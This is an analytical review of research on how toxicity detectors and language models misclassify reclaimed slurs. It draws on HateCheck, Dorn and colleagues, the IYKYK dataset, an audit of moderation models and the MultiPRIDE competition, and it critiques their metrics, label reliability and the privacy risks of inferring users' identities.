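The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation, which *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) uses to label posts. In pride reclamation, people use the word to express pride in their group and present it as an acceptable name for the group, as many have done with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie but still treat it as an unacceptable name for the group. For example, a Black man may greet a friend with the n-word but object when a white stranger does the same.

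When pride reclamation succeeds, an operator can take the word off its list, because outsiders can also say "queer history" without offence. Insular reclamation is harder to handle because the word remains a slur when outsiders use it. The same sentence can then be friendly or abusive depending on who wrote it, and a detector usually receives only the text.

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had transgender and non-binary annotators judge the same texts twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then supposing that the author didn't. The annotators labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

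The instructions account for part of that gap. Most of the harms they listed, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was an outsider. The labels also depended on how the author used the slur. Outsiders' texts were less likely to be labelled harmful if the author was quoting the slur, discussing it or recalling a time someone used it, and in-group authors' texts were more likely to be labelled harmful if the author applied the slur to other people.

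### Early tests

HateCheck includes 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The table shows how many each detector got right when Röttger and colleagues ran the test in December 2020 and January 2021. The f-word here is a slur for gay men, and the b-word is an insult for women.

| Slur | Cases | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
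| f-word, long and short forms | 32 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Queer | 15 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| b-word | 15 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| All | 81 | 32 | 27 | 23 | 15 |

The best of the four detectors correctly classified about 40% of the reclaimed cases, and the worst about 19%. All four flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective flagged 72% of the reclaimed cases and 66% of the 144 cases in which a slur expresses hate, while SiftNinja flagged 81% of the reclaimed cases and 50% of the hateful ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets probably contain different mixes of slurs, but it gives no evidence that any of these detectors could tell the two uses apart.

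One BERT model's high score on the n-word and b-word probably doesn't show that it can recognize reclamation either. It was trained with Davidson's offensive tweets labeled as not hateful, so if many of those tweets contained these two words, the model would have learned to treat both as not hateful, whoever used them.

Newer models have improved. In Wang and Song's 2026 test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged eight reclaimed slurs about Black people. If all eight were among the 19 n-word cases, it got 11 of those cases right, whereas Perspective had got none right.

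In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a related bias against tweets in African American English. They trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and classifiers from all five sets tended to label tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. The dialect is linked to the slur because a form of the n-word ending in "-a" is common among Black speakers. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed said that Black people more often reclaim this form, while the "-er" form more strongly signals malice. A detector that treats the two spellings alike can't use this difference to tell reclaimed uses from hateful ones.

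Dorn and colleagues describe research by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) in which a toxicity algorithm used on New York Times comments rated tweets by contestants on a drag show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. Drag performers often trade mock insults to build solidarity, and the words alone resemble abuse.

### Texts from non-binary Twitter users

Dorn and colleagues built their test from 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets that used slurs without apparent contempt and replaced each slur with a blank, which gave 109 templates. In one, the writer jokes that not everyone in the group can code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". They filled the blank in each template with eight words in turn, all of which people have used as slurs for LGBTQ+ people, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy".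 Two of six gender-queer annotators (an umbrella term that includes transgender and non-binary people) judged each text. The researchers dropped 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

They tested Perspective API, Detoxify and three language models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave each language model three prompts. The first gave a definition of harm, the second added whether the author belonged to the group, and the third also included four worked examples with explanations.

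On the 464 texts that both annotators thought clearly came from a member of the group, no model reached an F1 above 0.24 with any prompt. Dorn and colleagues conclude that models perform worst on these texts, even though the writers had made their identity clear.

But F1 is a poor measure here because so few of the 464 texts were harmful. Every recall figure in the results is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which implies that there were only 15. A detector that caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless texts would have an F1 of only about 0.54. False alarm rates are more informative. The table gives rough estimates of them, calculated from the published precision and recall and rounded to the nearest 5%, assuming an in-group author throughout.

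| Model | Prompt | False alarms, all texts | False alarms, texts signalling an in-group author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Definition only | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | Definition only | 70% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | Definition only | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | Identity and worked examples | 35% | 20% |
| Llama 2 | Identity and worked examples | 20% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Identity and worked examples | 10% | 5% |

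All three models therefore flagged fewer harmless texts when the wording revealed that the author belonged to the group, the opposite of what the F1 scores suggest. With the simplest prompt, they still flagged far too many. GPT-3.5's precision on all the texts was 18%, only slightly better than the 15.5% a program would get by flagging everything.

Telling the models who the author was and giving them examples helped more than the F1 scores reflect. Llama 2's false alarm rate fell from about 70% to 20%, while the share of harmful texts it found fell from 90% to 78%. Mistral had a low false alarm rate, but this is less impressive because it found only 28% of the harmful texts with the same prompt.

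The swapped slurs are the best evidence that the models relied on particular words. With the definition-only prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators. The choice of slur mattered less as the prompt included more context.

None of these rates applies to ordinary posts. Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, so at least one classifier was likely to get them wrong. This puts Detoxify, and probably Perspective, at a particular disadvantage because both were built with Jigsaw's data. The language models weren't used to select the tweets, but they may misclassify them too. Replacing one slur with another also produces sentences that nobody would write, and it can change which group counts as the in-group.

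### Disagreement within the community

If outsiders can't judge reclaimed language reliably, researchers can ask the community instead. Chance and colleagues did this for the IYKYK dataset, which contains 100 posts each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women in AI research. Each annotator chose one slur that their own community had reclaimed. Annotators judged whether a use was reclaimed, assuming the author was in-group. They also judged whether it was derogatory and whether a detector should report the post, first assuming an in-group author and then an out-group one.

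The annotators' agreement was low. Averaged over all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first column of the table gives alpha only for the question of whether the use was reclaimed at all. The other columns show the average gap between Perspective's identity attack score and the share of annotators who would report the post.

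| Slur | Alpha, reclaimed or not | Gap, in-group author | Gap, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted if the author was an outsider than if the author was Black. These comparisons are rough, because Chance and colleagues assumed that the scores were calibrated probabilities, which they may not be. But every post containing the word scored at least 0.40, including one that just expressed surprise that somebody had "doubled down", which suggests that the word alone raised the score. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used a British word for cigarettes that is also a slur.

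Chance and colleagues see the disagreement not as error but as evidence that people in one community have different histories with a word. Their interviews with seven annotators support this. One transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and considered it to belong mainly to gay men who aren't transgender. For that person, a gay man's friendly use of the word is still an outsider's use. Another interviewee had no answer to whether protecting someone who finds a word painful justifies removing the posts of people who use it among themselves.

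Seven interviews can show that a reclaimed slur may hurt some members of a community, but not how often it does. Reclamation can also help the people who practise it. *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez et al., 2026) cites psychological research by Galinsky and colleagues, who found that calling oneself by a derogatory label can increase one's sense of power and weaken the label's stigma.

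Some of the disagreement probably came from the task. Annotators had no training and couldn't see the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. For the first question, they had to assume an in-group author even when a post was plainly hostile, and some couldn't imagine the word as reclaimed there. Others had to label a post about an actual female dog. Two annotators gave opposite answers on the context of a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one read it as a reference to Beyoncé's album and the other as nonsense. More context would have resolved that disagreement without changing anyone's opinion of the slur.

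### Eight systems and a baseline

Chance and Chang then used the 300 posts to test possible successors to Perspective API, which closes at the end of December 2026. Their audit covers four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service) and four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B), with Perspective as a baseline. The audit was published in November 2026, but all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

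For each post, the researchers compared a system's answer, reclaimed or derogatory, with the annotators' majority label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything lower. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where Llama 3.1's 0.04 was the only positive value. Annotators had labelled 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service exceeded that figure, and only when the prompt included definitions.

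Purpose-built moderation systems were no better as a class than general models. The in-group annotators agreed about the n-word posts no more than expected by chance, so the labels can't support Chance and Chang's other claim, that every system failed most on language reclaimed by Black communities.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this matters. It estimates how strongly the average votes of one panel of k annotators would correlate with those of another panel like it:

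correlation = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

With six annotators, the predicted correlation is about 0.62 for the b-word and 0.39 for the f-word. For the n-word, alpha is slightly negative, so the formula predicts no useful correlation. If a second panel of Black annotators couldn't reproduce the first panel's labels, a detector can't be expected to either. The slurs rank in the same order by kappa as by annotator agreement, so unreliable labels could explain the whole pattern. The calculation uses average votes instead of majority labels and is only approximate. With 100 posts per slur, kappa values between about −0.2 and 0.2 could also arise by chance.

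Other evidence better supports the concern about Black users. HateCheck's n-word cases had clear labels, and three of the four older detectors got all of them wrong. In the audit, Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with the n-word and the f-word at high rates even when the majority considered the use reclaimed. Its written policy covers only content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people. Those rates are worrying even if some labels are wrong, because they suggest that the model reacts to the word itself.

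The scoring also has only two categories, reclaimed and derogatory. Annotators could mark a slur as "neither" kind of reclamation, and Chance and Chang counted that answer as derogatory. The post about cigarettes is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, so a detector that correctly allows such a post could be marked wrong.

WildGuard had the worst result. It flagged every reclaimed post, so its F1 for finding reclaimed uses was zero, and its accuracy was 37%. But its developers built it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, not to judge social media posts. Chance and Chang acknowledge this mismatch but argue that platforms increasingly reuse such systems for purposes like this. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts, but it doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its intended task.

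The figures for OpenAI's moderation service also call for caution. The service normally returns only category scores, but the audit reports labels and written reasons from it and describes it as sharing a base model with GPT-4o. The labels and reasons probably came from a language model used with the service, so a site that uses the service alone may get different results.

### Adding a definition of reclamation to the prompt

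General models take instructions in words, so an operator can try to fix the problem by explaining reclamation in the prompt. The audit's longer prompt defined a reclaimed use as one that expresses "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" and a derogatory use as one that disparages someone. F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Chance and Chang ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which have fixed output formats, only once.

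F1 can rise without much improvement in telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with a longer policy that added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, but a program that labelled every post reclaimed would score 0.74. On average, the statement lowered ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. But for the n-word the drop was almost the same for both kinds (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word it was larger for derogatory posts. An operator could have achieved much of this by raising the threshold for flagging posts, with the same risk of missing real abuse.

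Adding definitions to the prompt clearly changed the models' explanations. Without definitions, the explanations cited features of the post, such as laughing emojis, hashtags or playful tone. With definitions, they repeated words from the prompt, including "camaraderie" and "low opinion", whichever label the model chose. Explanations for the three slurs also became more alike. Moderators who rely on such explanations would learn less about the post.

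Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't supply the judgement that reclaimed language requires. Their experiment can't establish that, because the longer prompt added both the definitions and an instruction to assume an in-group author. The annotators had worked under that assumption, but the shorter prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the models the same assumption as the annotators. A fairer test would state the assumption in both prompts and add the definitions to only one. It would also need posts on which annotators agree, because models that interpret posts better won't reliably score higher when the labels are nearly random.

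Dorn and colleagues' results suggest that other kinds of prompt may help. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave fewer false alarms when the prompt included worked examples as well as a statement about the author. Neither study tested a large 2026 model with a detailed policy and examples chosen by the community.

### Reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English

The MultiPRIDE competition tested whether detectors can recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in three languages. Its dataset contains 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022 (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). The organisers first searched for slurs and other terms for gay people, then favoured posts with words such as "pride" or "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses. Five annotators judged each post, and the majority decided its label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether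 they identified as LGBTQ+.

Nineteen teams took part. The table combines the organisers' figures with the final ranking of text-only detectors, as reported in *NamDang at MultiPride@EVALITA 2026* (Dang, Vo and Dang, 2026). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed posts and for other posts. The last column gives one team's best score on reclaimed posts alone. That team ranked near the top in Spanish and English.

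| Language | Reclaimed posts | Annotators' alpha | Organisers' baseline, macro F1 | Best macro F1 | F1 on reclaimed posts, Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 19% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Spanish | 15% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| English | 9% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The English scores are worse than they look, because a program that never answered "reclaimed" would still have a macro F1 of about 0.48 by doing very well on the 91% of posts that were not reclaimed uses. A fine-tuned encoder in *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026) had a macro F1 of 0.57 in English, but it found only 21% of the reclaimed uses (recall), and only 21% of the posts it labeled reclaimed were correctly labeled (precision).

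As in the November audit, scores were highest where annotators agreed most. Dang and colleagues suggest that English is hard because reclaimed use is so widespread and often depends on who is speaking. Unreliable labels are at least as likely an explanation. In one of the organisers' English examples of reclaimed use, the writer says they use a slur for transgender people only when talking about car parts. The writer praises transgender people but doesn't reclaim the slur. Reclaimed posts are also rare in the English data, which would lower the score for that class.

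The Italian results are more encouraging. An alpha of 0.60 is lower than content analysts usually want, but it is far above the values for IYKYK, so people don't always disagree about reclamation. The organisers' Italian baseline, an ordinary BERT model, came within three points of the winner. But many of these posts contain plain signs of pride, which the organisers had searched for, and a sarcastic exchange between friends would probably be harder to classify.

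The best English system, by Alcántara and colleagues, combined Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) with a database of reclaimed terms and a search for similar labelled posts. In Spanish, the same system labelled 33.5% of posts as reclaimed, while annotators labelled only 15% that way. A site that used it on Spanish posts would mistake many insults for expressions of pride and leave them up.

Adding machine-written training examples gave mixed results. Dang and colleagues trained one detector with them and another without them. On reclaimed posts in English, the detector trained with them had an F1 of 0.32, and the other had 0.24. In Italian and Spanish, the detector trained without them did slightly better. The two detectors used different encoders, so the examples may not be responsible for either difference.

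### Guessing who wrote a post

Because the author's identity matters so much, MultiPRIDE also let teams use the short biographies on authors' profiles in Italian and Spanish. Alcántara and colleagues report that biographies brought a 14% relative improvement in Italian and almost no change in Spanish. But the results they summarise beside the 14% figure are the share of posts labelled reclaimed and the average confidence. Neither measures accuracy, so the figure is weak evidence that biographies help.

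Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer users' identity explicitly. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judge from each post and biography whether the user seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They trained one encoder to predict that judgement and combined it with a second encoder for detecting reclaimed slurs.

The combined system did no better than a single encoder. On the development data, its average F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for the single encoder, and these differences could be due to chance. Both systems received the biographies, so this comparison tests only the value of guessing identity. On the official test, the combined system scored 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, no better than the organisers' baselines, which used only the text.

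Judging whether the posts' authors were affiliated with the community didn't help, partly because members can also mention a slur neutrally, quote an attacker or insult someone. DeepSeek judged about 40% of the authors to be affiliated, but annotators labelled only 19% of the Italian training posts and 15% of the Spanish ones as reclaimed uses. Biographies are also often uninformative. One author in the Spanish data who used a slur with evident pride described himself only as an architect from Popayán in Colombia.

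A program that guesses group membership fairly accurately can still be wrong about most of the people it identifies as members. Suppose that 5% of a site's users belong to a group, and the program guesses correctly for 80% of members and 80% of outsiders. Of every 1,000 users, it would identify 40 of the 50 members, along with 190 outsiders. Only 17% of the people it identified would belong to the group, and the other ten members would lose the protection. That percentage would be higher among people who use reclaimed slurs, but the site would have to guess about everyone who posts one, including people who post them as abuse.

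The system would also be easy to cheat. If a rainbow flag or pronouns in a biography led to more lenient treatment, people who wanted to harass gay users could add either one. Gay users who aren't open about their sexuality wouldn't benefit, since they leave such signs out on purpose.

A platform that guesses its users' identities to improve detection creates a record of who is probably gay, transgender or Black, without those people's consent. In some countries, a leak or a government demand could expose them to violence or prosecution, and a wrong guess could do the same to someone outside the group. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and say they used the guesses only to train their model, not to identify individuals. Chance and colleagues oppose any prediction of authors' identities to improve detection, because it supports surveillance. Their position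 is stronger because the one direct test found no benefit.

Detectors can use evidence that is less intrusive than an author's profile. In the template about coding, the words "some of us" show that the author belongs to the group. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed on such a signal in 464 texts, more than half of their dataset. However, tweets by people who list pronouns in their profiles may contain more of these signals than most tweets do. Earlier messages in a conversation can also show whether two people are joking with each other or one is harassing the other.

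Another approach is to let readers choose what to hide, for example with a switch that filters out the n-word. Chance and colleagues describe an earlier user study in which a participant objected to such a switch because it would also hide posts by African Americans who use the word among themselves. Readers who find the word painful would gain some control, but the people who wrote those posts would lose part of their audience without breaking any rule.

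Chance and Chang recommend that human moderators review posts whose meaning depends on the speaker, and that the communities concerned help write the policy. Moderators would need to see more than the post, since even in-group annotators couldn't agree when they saw only the post. A moderator who opens the poster's profile is also guessing at identity, but only for one disputed post, so the platform doesn't have to store an identity label for every user.
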